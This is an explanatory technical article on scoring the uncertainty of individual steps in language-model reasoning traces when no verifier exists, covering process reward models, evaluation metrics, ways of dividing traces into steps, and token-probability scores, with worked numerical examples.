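# Measuring uncertainty in individual reasoning steps when no verifier exists

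## What is being measured when a single reasoning step is scored

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they give an answer. When part of that reasoning is wrong, it helps to know which part, because a person can recheck one step with far less effort than forty, and a program can send the model back to where the error began. Step-level uncertainty estimation is the attempt to give each step a number that indicates how much to trust it. This is hardest when no procedure can check the step directly and the number has to be used instead.

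### Traces and verifiers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one, and the text with that token added becomes the input for the next position. The text that the model writes before its answer is its reasoning trace. Researchers cut the trace into steps, often lines or sentences, and the question together with all steps up to a given point is a prefix. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, write the probability of a trace $y$ of $T$ steps, given a question $x$, as

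$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the steps before step $t$. Each factor measures how likely that piece of text was to come next. None of them measures whether the step is correct.

Scoring a step for correctness requires a verifier, a procedure that decides whether the step is correct independently of the model's own confidence. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a function that takes the problem and the steps so far and returns "yes" if the last step is a valid inference from the rest, assuming the rest is correct. If an earlier step is wrong, the function may return anything. An imperfect verifier can accept a wrong step (a soundness error) or reject a right one (a completeness error). Balcan and colleagues consider soundness errors more harmful because later reasoning builds on the accepted mistake,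 whereas a rejected step often requires only another attempt.

Good verifiers exist for some reasoning steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) lists arithmetic checks, constraint checks in symbolic puzzles, proof checking in formal systems and replaying an agent's tool calls. Many other automatic checks cover only the end product, by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the finished code against tests. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives an example of what these checks can miss. The right choice of drug may depend on whether someone first looked at kidney function, allergies and other medication, so a check on the choice alone can reward a procedure that would fail in a different case.

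Proof assistants such as Lean check formal proofs mechanically, but an informal proof has no final answer to compare, and translating it into Lean takes expert effort, as *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out. A step can also fail in Lean even when the mathematics is sound. In the paper's blind review of steps whose errors belonged to the formalisation, a judge model (a language model asked to label steps) rated 77 to 93% of them as sound, depending on the kind of error.

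In planning, even the standard for judging a step is unclear. Whether booking a particular flight to a conference is a good step depends on the traveller's wishes and the rest of the plan. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that in such agent tasks, researchers have to estimate the correctness of a single action from the final outcome.

In law and medicine, a step's score depends on expert opinion. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated each step of a model's legal assessment from 1 to 5 against what the European Court of Human Rights had written. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) used 59,771 step labels for 1,389 court decisions, and legal experts reviewed them item by item. Experts also disagree. In *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026),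 physicians labeled 5,763 steps of medical reasoning twice, and the two sets of labels matched on 84.7% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Labellers agree even less on free-form argument. In an audit for *PRO-Step* (2026), a project on models that search for documents while they reason, agreement between two models' labels (kappa) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.12 for steps of open reasoning, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage added useful information. The open reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the lower figure is rough. Even so, a score can hardly agree with a supposedly correct label more closely than competent labellers agree with each other.

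Where no verifier is at hand, researchers compute a proxy, a score that takes the place of the verifier's verdict.

### Four things a step score can track

The score for a single reasoning step can be a proxy for at least four things. Local validity is whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps, assuming those are correct. Truth is whether the step's claim is correct, regardless of what came before it. Success probability is the chance that continuing the reasoning after this step leads to a correct final answer. Model certainty is how concentrated the model's distribution is over what comes next.

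A small example shows how they differ. A school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils, hands out 58 pencils and gets 25 back. How many does it have? The correct answer is 408 − 58 + 25 = 375. Suppose a model writes the four steps below. The numbers in the last two columns are invented. Certainty is the probability of the most likely next step, which in each case is the step the model wrote.

| Step | Locally valid? | Claim true? | Success probability after the step | Model certainty |
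|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion: 24 is two dozen, so 17 boxes hold 34 dozen pencils. | Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Product: 34 × 12 = 418, so there are 418 pencils. | No | No | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Subtraction: 418 − 58 = 360, so 360 pencils remain. | Yes | No | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Addition: 360 + 25 = 375, so the school has 375 pencils. | No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.40 |

A model can assign a probability close to 1 to a product that is wrong by ten. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also separates token probability from correctness. A logically flawed step can have high token probability, and a correct step can have low probability because it is novel.

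The subtraction is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call this an accumulation error, as opposed to a native error such as the wrong product. Datasets label accumulation errors in incompatible ways. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label every step after the first failure incorrect, so they would mark the subtraction wrong. *BioPRM* (2026), a project on laboratory protocols, does not automatically mark a step incorrect because an earlier step was, so it could label the subtraction correct. A score that flags the subtraction as an error could therefore count as a hit in one dataset and a false alarm in the other.

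Converting to dozens is correct and harmless, but it is a detour. Labellers who can choose only "right" or "wrong" must mark it right. The instructions for *VersaPRM* (2025) add a middle grade, "OK", for correct steps that are redundant or make only partial progress. Fadeeva and colleagues describe a more serious kind of detour, in which models restate the problem or list its constraints without finding a strategy. Each such step earns a high correctness score, while the prefix remains unlikely to lead to a right answer. Their method therefore keeps separate scores for the chance that the step is correct, given correct earlier steps, and the chance that the prefix ends in a right answer.

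Then the final addition is off by ten in the other direction, and the errors cancel. The inference is invalid but the claim is true, and the mistake raises the success probability to nearly 1. Models also reach correct answers despite faulty steps in practice. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites ProcessBench, a set of model-written mathematical solutions whose steps people have labeled. In that set, 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers to Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems contain errors in their reasoning. The errors can also be non-arithmetical. Zheng and colleagues show a medical trace, built to contain an error, that invents a laboratory result, relies on it in later steps and still arrives at the correct diagnosis.

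Lee and Hockenmaier's survey divides step quality somewhat differently, into groundedness (whether the step fits the facts in the question), validity, coherence (whether the things the step relies on have already appeared) and utility, which includes success probability. They list model uncertainty as a way of measuring quality rather than a kind of quality. That seems right, because a model's certainty about a step matters only to the extent that it correlates with one of those qualities.

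All of this concerns the written text. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. This is a separate property, and a faithful trace can still be wrong.

### Process reward models

The usual alternative to a hand-made proxy is a model trained to score steps. A process reward model takes a prefix and returns a probability that its last step is correct. Balcan and colleagues call such models learned verifiers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* objects that they can be gamed because they predict a verdict rather than establish it, as a programmatic check would. By the definition above, they are also proxies, though expensive ones, and their training labels determine what they are proxies for.

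For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI gathered the early large collection of human labels, with 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. At the time, they wrote, there was "no simple way to automate process supervision". Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading or technically valid but poor. The training labels stopped at the first incorrect step, and many later projects did the same. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues also define their target as the position of the first error, because the correctness of a step may become ambiguous after it.

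Rollouts use sampling instead of people to label steps. A model continues from the prefix several times, and the label depends on how many continuations reach the known correct answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) drew eight continuations per step and labeled a step correct if any of them succeeded. In the pencils example, with the invented success probability of 0.15, that rule would label the wrong product correct with probability 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%. It would almost certainly label the mistaken addition correct.

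Zhang and colleagues explain that rollouts estimate the prospects of a prefix, which is a value model's task, while a process reward model is meant to assess the current step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that rollout labels correlate poorly with human ones regardless of the number of samples or the strength of the model, as one would expect if more sampling only sharpens the estimate of a different quantity. Rollouts also need a known final answer, so they can't be used for proofs or most advice.

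Judge models need neither annotators nor answer keys. Zhang and colleagues showed that models trained on a judge's labels found errors better than models trained on rollouts, but worse than models trained on human labels. Judges have improved a good deal since then, but they are still not verifiers. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 200 proofs with step labels derived from Lean. The models matched these labels on every step in 71.7 to 80.3% of the proofs. Errors in the labels may explain some of the shortfall. In an audit of the wider pool of proofs, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound in each of the two largest classes of supposed mathematical error. Because Claude Opus 5 was also one of the models tested, the audit cannot settle whether the labels or the models were right.

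### Measuring how well a score finds wrong steps

Three measures recur in this literature, and the pencil steps are enough to compute them. If model certainty is the score and local validity is the target, the wrong steps are the product (scored 0.90) and the addition (0.40), and the right steps are the conversion (0.60) and the subtraction (0.98).

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong item as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one; random scoring gives 0.5. Here, two wrong steps and two right steps make four wrong-right pairs. The addition has lower certainty than both right steps, and the product has lower certainty than the subtraction but not than the conversion. The score orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

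An AUROC is close to meaningless without a stated target, because the choice of target matters as much as the choice of score. If "wrong" means that the claim is false, the wrong steps are the product and the subtraction. These steps have the highest certainty of all, so the AUROC of certainty falls to 0. Using success probability as the score instead gives an AUROC of 1.0 against truth and 0.25 against local validity.

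PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is traced by flagging steps in order from most to least doubtful. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that have been flagged. Flagging the addition gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. The conversion is flagged next, but it is correct, so precision is 2/3 once the product is flagged. The area is commonly computed by averaging the precision at each wrong step, and the average of 1 and 2/3 is 0.83. Chance level is the base rate, the share of steps that are wrong, which is 0.5 here.

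Real traces mostly have lower base rates. Replacing each right step with ten identical copies lowers the base rate to 9%. AUROC stays at 0.75, but PR-AUC falls to 0.58 because catching the product now takes twelve flags, ten of them false. The same effect appears in *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, where the best process reward model had an AUROC of 0.825 on steps, but three out of four of its flags inside correctly answered solutions were false.

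Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, usually computed within groups of similar confidence. The conversion and the addition have an average certainty of 0.50, and one of the two is right, so their gap is zero. The product and the subtraction have an average certainty of 0.94, and one of the two is right, so their gap is 0.44. The calibration error over all four steps is the average of these gaps, 0.22. A score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. In the medical question answering of *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026), higher-confidence predictions were more often correct, but the confidence values did not match the accuracy. Scores with no natural scale from 0 to 1, such as entropy, must be converted into probabilities before their calibration error can be computed.

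### What each kind of proxy needs

*ChainUQ* (2026) lists the main sources of uncertainty signals as probes of internal states, confidence that the model expresses in words, disagreement among samples, and measures based on meaning. Token probabilities are another main source. Users often have to choose among these based on which they can obtain, before they consider accuracy.

Scores from token probabilities use numbers the model already computes as it generates text, so they require little extra computation where the provider releases those numbers. They measure the model's certainty most directly. Scores from internal states require the network's activations, and Nwadike and colleagues observe that the makers of many frontier systems release neither activations nor weights.

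Sampling requires only the ability to run the model again, but it takes many extra generations. Continuations from a prefix estimate the probability of success if the right answer is known; otherwise, they measure only how much the answers agree. Liu and colleagues instead compare each step with the steps of other complete traces. This works on closed models, but the main form of the method requires knowing which reference traces ended correctly. The least demanding proxies need only the finished text. They use an entailment model, which judges whether one passage follows from another, a judge model, or the original model's ratings of its own steps. These proxies can assess local validity or truth directly, but they rely on the judgment of a fallible model, either a second one or the one that produced the trace.

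## How a reasoning trace is divided into steps

Scoring a reasoning step requires deciding where it begins and ends. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier work and finds no consensus on how to do this. It sorts the existing rules into four families: cutting at single tokens or sentences, cutting at paragraph breaks, cutting during generation (at a special marker that the prompt asks for, or where the model's uncertainty is high), and asking a model to divide the text. The paper itself uses paragraph breaks because most recent research does.

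### What different rules do to one passage

Here is an invented solution to a version of the pencils problem, with its blank lines kept:

> The school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils. Altogether that is
>
> 17 × 24 = 408.
>
> It hands out 58, which leaves 350. Then 25 come back, so it has 375.
>
> Wait, did the 58 include those 25? Either way they are back in the cupboard. The answer is 375.

| Rule | Steps | Result |
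|---|---|---|
| Cut after every sentence | 7 | Most claims stand alone, some without their context |
| Cut at every blank line | 4 | The first step breaks off before its result |
| Cut at a blank line only after a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark | 3 | The equation rejoins the words that introduce it |
| Cut at "Wait" or "Alternatively" | 2 | The whole calculation is one step and the check is another |
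| Merge until a step has at least 200 characters | 1 | The passage has only about 240 characters |

The table omits two other rules because they need more than the finished text. One splits the trace at labels such as "Step 1:", which have to be requested before the model writes. The other splits it at points of low confidence, which requires the token probabilities.

In this example, splitting by sentence comes closest to one claim per step, but nobody could judge "Either way they are back in the cupboard" without the question before it. Belkhiter and colleagues add that a single step of mathematics often takes several sentences. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) compared splitting by sentence with splitting by paragraph on 100 traces, sorting each segment by the kind of mental process it expressed. Splitting by sentence raised the share of segments that expressed only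 one kind of process from 73.2% to 89.0%, but also raised the number of segments per trace from 112 to 182. The overall mix of processes stayed broadly the same.

Reasoning traces are usually split into steps at blank lines. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that this is practical because reasoning models appear to write blank lines between thoughts by default. In the traces Belkhiter and colleagues counted, the average step had only 28 to 46 tokens on every dataset, so harder questions had more steps rather than longer ones. One 14-billion-parameter model wrote 14 steps per trace on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 469 on problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

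Some researchers have to merge steps again when traces are that long. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* joins neighbouring steps to keep each trace to at most 100, because its analysis takes a lot of computation to run on more. On the AIME traces above, the same cap would put four or five paragraphs into each step, while a GSM8K step would still be a single paragraph.

Blank lines also tend to separate an equation from its explanation. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) therefore splits traces only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence (third row of the table), and reports that this works better on code and long algebra.

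Some methods split a trace at marker words, where the reasoning seems to change direction. *Beyond the Last Answer* (Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem, 2025) splits at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", and treats a trace without any marker as a single step. The resulting steps depend heavily on which markers are chosen. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) includes "so" among its markers, and a cut at every "so" would break the sentence about the 25 returned pencils in two. Marker lists also don't transfer well between models. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) found that "therefore" was frequent in traces from Qwen3 and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models but less common in those from GPT-OSS, and it selects keywords separately for each model family.

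### Steps with a single purpose

*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides a trace into "chunks" that are meant to be complete enough for a judge model to assess. Each chunk should serve one objective, such as setting up an equation or carrying out one self-contained calculation, and its lines should form a continuous train of thought. A new chunk should begin when the work enters a new phase, for example when it moves from solving for a variable to verifying the answer.

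The example comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Splitting at blank lines cuts the simplification of one term into at least five pieces, one of which is only "Similarly, for the second term, we have:". The chunk rules keep the simplification whole, which gives a judge the context it needs but makes a verdict of "wrong" less exact. For instance, one line turns x + yi − i + 2 into (x + 2) + yi and loses the −i. Under the blank-line rule, this line is its own step, so flagging it would show exactly where the error is, while the chunk includes several other equations.

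To apply the rules, Xiong and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B divide correct solutions eight times each and kept only the divisions that reproduced the original text exactly. They then fine-tuned smaller models on this data to write their own chunk boundaries. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

The check for exact reproduction is necessary because a model that divides a text may also alter it. *Reasoning Jury* warns of this, and also that the boundaries can change between runs. The segmentation prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires every character of the trace to appear in exactly one piece. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) rules out alterations by having the program supply the trace as fixed text, so that the model decides only whether to place a boundary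 between consecutive fragments.

Some benchmarks now use a model to divide traces into steps. *ABDUCTIONBENCH* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026), which tests how well models infer explanations from evidence, uses one judge model to divide each trace and another to score the result. An unusual score could therefore come from the trace, the division or the scoring.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) describes PUMA, a method for stopping a model once its reasoning begins to repeat itself. PUMA forms larger steps without a second model. It first cuts the trace at blank lines and uses simple text cues to assign each paragraph a role, such as setup, calculation, self-correction or verification. It then joins short neighbouring paragraphs with compatible roles, aiming for steps of 200 to 1,000 characters, but keeps the boundaries at numbered paragraphs and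 major changes of role. Min and colleagues explain that very short steps are too noisy for detecting repetition and very long ones can hide it. At roughly four characters per token, the average paragraph in Belkhiter and colleagues' counts is shorter than 200 characters, so PUMA would often join two or more.

### How the cut changes the score

A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose six tokens have surprisals of 0.1, 0.1, 2.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the third was the unexpected one. A program can treat the six tokens as one step or split them into two steps of three.

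| Summary of the step | As one step | As two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.5 | 2.2 and 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.73 and 0.10 |
| Maximum | 2.0 | 2.0 and 0.1 |

A rule that flags any step whose mean exceeds 0.5 does not flag the single step, but it flags the first half after the step is cut in two, even though the model, the text and the probabilities are the same.

The three summaries combine in different ways. If two neighbouring steps have $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens, sums $S_1$ and $S_2$, means $M_1$ and $M_2$, and maxima $X_1$ and $X_2$, then the merged step has

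$$S = S_1 + S_2, \qquad M = \frac{n_1 M_1 + n_2 M_2}{n_1 + n_2}, \qquad X = \max(X_1, X_2).$$

The merged step's mean lies between the means of its two parts. If the merged mean exceeds a threshold, at least one part's mean does too, but a part's mean can exceed the threshold when the merged mean does not. Merging can therefore hide a doubtful passage, as it does here.

Summing surprisals causes the opposite error, because a whole step can exceed a threshold that neither of its parts reaches. With the threshold at 2.3, the single step is flagged but neither half is. The reverse cannot happen. Surprisals are never negative, so if one part is above the threshold, the whole step is too.

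Only the maximum gives the same result whether steps are merged or kept separate, because a merged step exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one of its parts does. But longer steps have more chances to contain an unusual token, so comparing steps of very different lengths by their maximum mostly measures length. If each token independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, 26% of 30-token steps and 95% of 300-token steps would contain at least one such token.

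Averaging the step scores over the whole trace does not remove the problem. If the cuts isolate the unexpected token, the three steps have means of 0.1, 2.0 and 0.1, which average 0.73 instead of 0.42.

Cutting at points of low confidence introduces circularity, because the surprisal that determines where a step begins can also raise that step's score. For example, a cut just before the unexpected token gives means of 0.10 and 0.58, which puts the second step above the threshold of 0.5. Belkhiter and colleagues note that such cuts often fall between equations.

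Labels also depend on how the trace is divided. If one step in a trace of 20 is wrong and a program joins the steps in pairs, the base rate of wrong steps doubles from 5% to 10%, and so does the chance level of PR-AUC. Precision figures from two studies with different step sizes are therefore hard to compare, even if both used the same traces.

Success probability is more robust, since it is measured at a point in the text and doesn't depend on how the earlier text is divided. Finer cuts only add more points. But labels based on the change between points do depend on the cuts. Under one of Xiong and colleagues' rules, a step counts as good if the success probability after it, divided by the probability before it, exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.8 for their smaller model. If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.49 and then to 0.40, both ratios are about 0.82, so both steps count as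 good. If the same text is treated as one step, the ratio is 0.67 and the step counts as bad.

Hammoud and colleagues' measure also depends on the number of steps. They continue the reasoning from the end of each step to get one answer per step, then compute the entropy of those answers. With $n$ steps, the entropy can't exceed $\log_2 n$. A trace without marker words has only one step, so it yields one answer and an entropy of zero, the same as if a hundred answers all agreed.

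### What numbered steps do to the reasoning

Asking the model to write "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on makes the steps easy to separate, but the model might not otherwise have written the same trace. The request becomes part of the input, so every later token probability depends on it. A numbered format may also discourage the doubling back that "Wait" usually introduces, which would suppress some of the hesitation that an uncertainty score is supposed to measure.

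The labels also change the mean surprisal. If "Step 2:" adds three nearly certain tokens, each with a surprisal of 0.01, to the six-token example, the mean falls from 0.42 to 0.28. Leaving the label tokens out of the average prevents this, but does not remove the effect of the request on the rest of the text.

Belkhiter and colleagues consider forced markers inefficient because they add tokens, and unreliable because pre-training does not prepare models to write them. Fine-tuning seems to work better. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Xiong and colleagues' smaller chunk-writing model scored 44.7%, against 44.2% for the original, and the larger one scored 73.3%, the same as its original. The chunk-writing models' solutions were 4 to 5% longer. These results are good evidence that the boundaries did not harm accuracy, though they could still have changed the model's confidence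 in individual steps.

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction of an earlier study by Zhao, prompted models to put each step on its own line, but its segmenter split traces at blank lines. A trace that followed the prompt exactly therefore counted as a single step, and the study excluded traces with fewer than two. This removed 185 of 1,319 GSM8K problems (14%) for a Mistral model, but only 0.2% for Llama-3.1. Zhao's marker-based rule had excluded no problems.

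The reproduction also capped each trace at eight steps and put everything after the seventh into the eighth. Zhao's chains averaged 4.9 steps, so the original did not need a cap. In the reproduction, the final entropy of a chain longer than eight steps could cover any amount of reasoning, so it was not comparable with that of a chain within the cap.

### How far segmenters agree

*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which studies how evenly information is distributed across reasoning steps, defends splitting traces at blank lines as a common and practical default but acknowledges that "explicit empirical validation of step segmentation strategies remains limited". Two comparisons of segmentation strategies do report numerical results.

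*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared the step boundaries set by its rules, which use transition words, numbering and sentence-final punctuation, with human boundaries on 350 traces. The number of steps differed by at most one in 91.1% of traces. The F1 score for boundaries, which combines the share of the rules' boundaries that people also placed with the share of people's boundaries that the rules found, was 0.87. Switching to the human boundaries changed the category of fewer than 4% of steps and moved the study's main alignment measure by less than 0.02. These results support using the rules for categories and averages, but they are weaker support for flagging individual steps, where one misplaced boundary can change the verdict.

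*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared how a marker-based program and GPT-5 Mini split 545 traces from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The program's steps matched the model's in 91.5% of cases. Almost all the rest were too coarse, joining text that GPT-5 Mini separated. The mismatches were concentrated, with more than a tenth of the steps wrong in 13.3% of traces.

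The agreement is probably higher than it would be against an independent reference, because GPT-5 Mini also helped choose the marker words. The direction of the errors matters for scoring, because when a step is too coarse, its mean can hide an uncertain token.

### Step size and finding errors

Xiong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on error detection. They trained judge models on both kinds of step and tested them on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with correct final answers and accuracy on those with incorrect ones.

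| How the 1.5-billion-parameter judge learned | Trained on blank-line steps | Trained on chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, labels from success probability | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Supervised, labels from change in success probability | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, labels from success probability | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, labels from change in success probability | 31.0 | 36.2 |

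Chunks helped only when the judge was trained with reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues suggest that chunking removes uninformative steps and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to them. ProcessBench comes with its own steps, so the comparison shows that chunks can be better training material for a judge, but not that a score computed from token probabilities would find more errors in chunks than in paragraphs.

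Smaller steps can work better than larger ones. *ToolPRM* (2025) trained reward models for function calling, where a model writes structured calls to outside programs, and the reward models with the finest steps were the most accurate. This held even for judging whole sequences of calls, a measure that does not depend on step size. Finer steps probably help here because a function call has natural parts, such as its name and arguments, and each can be right or wrong on its own. Free text has no such fixed parts, so a cut can come at an awkward place. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes reward models that penalise valid partial steps for this reason.

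An intermediate step size may work best for a given task. *StepMathAgent* (2025) had GPT-4o divide mathematical solutions into roughly 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 steps before grading them. As the number of steps rose, the grades first approached human grades and then moved away from them.

Experiments that use step scores for training show a similar pattern, although they measure final accuracy rather than error detection. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cut traces into pieces of fixed length and penalised the unhelpful ones. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 86.5% with 350-token pieces and 83.6% with 150-token pieces. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, accuracy fell from 34.0% to 29.0% when the pieces were lengthened from 350 to 650 tokens. In *GRPO-VPS* (2026), placing boundaries at informative decision points worked better than dividing traces into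 equal segments.

None of this gives a step size that suits every score. A judge model needs enough text to follow the argument, but a mean over token probabilities loses local detail as the step grows. A threshold tuned on steps of one size should be used only with the division rule that produced those steps. Min and colleagues, for example, divide the text the same way when they train their detector and when they use it.

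### Graphs and clusters of steps

A list places each step after the previous one, whether or not it uses the previous step's result. Suppose a model works out the price of some apples, then the price of some pears, and then adds the two. The pear price comes after the apple price but does not depend on it. In a dependency graph, each step is a node, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the second uses the first one's result. Here both prices have arrows to the total, with no arrow between them. An error in the apple price casts doubt on the total but not on the pear price, and some confidence scores use this distinction.

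*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) arranges long traces as trees. DeepSeek-V3 first writes a short outline of the reasoning, and a program cuts the trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me verify". DeepSeek-V3 then matches each piece to points in the outline and labels it as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification. A piece that returns to an earlier point starts a new branch. The tree's arrows therefore show progress through the outline, which is not quite the same as logical dependence.

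Jiang and colleagues then used the trees to predict whether each trace had ended in a correct answer. These predictions were on average 5.63 percentage points more accurate than predictions from length alone. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the gain was 12.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 0.6 points on programming problems. Length is a weak baseline, and the tree method also used a more powerful classifier, so the gain can't be attributed to the tree structure alone. The test also measured only whether final answers were correct, and a tree that predicts failure may not show which step caused it.

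Clustering compares steps across many traces for the same question. After a program divides the traces into steps, an embedding model turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and steps with similar numbers form a cluster. "17 × 24 = 408" and "24 times 17 gives 408" should fall in the same cluster. Each trace then becomes a path through the clusters, and one can count how often traces that pass through a given cluster end in each answer.

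If a program clusters steps by merging any two that are similar, a cluster can end up containing steps with nothing in common, because the first may resemble the second and the second the third without the first resembling the third. Requiring each new step to resemble every step already in the cluster prevents this. Where a trace is divided also affects the clusters, because a sentence with two claims belongs in two of them. A step in a large cluster is common but may still be wrong, since many traces can share the same mistake.

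Min and colleagues describe a related measure within a single trace. They group the most recent steps by meaning and define the entropy of the groups as

$$\mathrm{RSE}_w(t) = -\sum_c p_t(c)\log p_t(c),$$

where $p_t(c)$ is the share of the last $w$ steps that belongs to group $c$. A high value indicates varied reasoning and a low value repetition. PUMA does not calculate this while it runs, because clustering would be too slow, and instead measures how similar neighbouring steps are. The entropy would also depend on the cut. Three restatements of one result and one new idea give 0.56, using natural logarithms. If the three restatements form a single paragraph, the same text has two steps and an entropy of 0.69, so it looks more varied.

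### What a definition of a step should satisfy

A usable definition of a step has to be reproducible. Fixed text patterns are easy to reproduce if the study reports the exact pattern, the word list, any minimum length and any cap on the number of steps. If a model divides the trace, reporting its prompt is not enough, because another run may place the boundaries elsewhere. Saving the boundaries with the data solves this problem.

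Each step should also contain one checkable claim. In the pencils passage, splitting at blank lines makes one step too small and another too large. "Altogether that is" has no result to check, while the third paragraph contains both a subtraction and an addition, so a single label could not record that one was right and the other wrong. Steps can be small without losing context, because a judge can read the whole prefix and give a verdict on only the last claim.

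A conclusion about a score should hold under another reasonable way of dividing the trace. If mean surprisal finds errors better than a rival score in paragraphs but worse in sentences, its advantage applies only to paragraphs. Repeating the analysis with a second division takes little compute for scores based on token probabilities, because the existing probabilities only need to be regrouped. It takes more for scores based on sampling, because each new boundary needs its own set of continuations.

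## Scores computed from token probabilities

Some scores computed from token probabilities use only the probability of each token the model wrote. Others use the whole distribution, including the tokens it could have written instead.

### Seven scores for one step

Suppose a model continues the pencils solution with "leaving 350 pencils", which takes three tokens. To keep the arithmetic short, this model chooses among only four tokens at each position, though real vocabularies have tens of thousands or more. The probabilities are invented, and all logarithms are natural.

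| Token written | Its probability | Probabilities of the other three | Surprisal | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaving | 0.20 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.61 | 1.28 |
| 350 | 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| pencils | 0.70 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.94 |

If $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, and the model wrote $y_i$ there, then the surprisal and the token entropy are

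$$s_i = -\log p_i(y_i), \qquad H_i = -\sum_{v} p_i(v)\log p_i(v).$$

Entropy is the average surprisal of a next token drawn from the model's own distribution. The surprisal of "leaving" is higher than the entropy at that position because sampling happened to produce one of the less likely tokens.

For a step of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the usual summaries are as follows.

| Score | Formula | Value here |
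|---|---|---|
| Summed surprisal | $\sum_i s_i$ | 2.00 |
| Mean surprisal | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | $\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\right)$ | 1.95 |
| Mean token entropy | $\bar H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H_i$ | 0.80 |
| Maximum token entropy | $\max_i H_i$ | 1.28 |
| Variance of token entropy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (H_i - \bar H)^2$ | 0.22 |
| Self-certainty | $-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_i\sum_v \log\left(V p_i(v)\right)$ | 0.88 |

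Summed surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole step. If a step's three tokens have probabilities 0.20, 0.97 and 0.70, the step has probability 0.136 and summed surprisal 2.00. Perplexity is the exponential of mean surprisal, so both rank steps in the same order. This step's perplexity is 1.95, so the model's average uncertainty was about that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The variance of surprisal is high when a step mixes high-probability and low-probability tokens.

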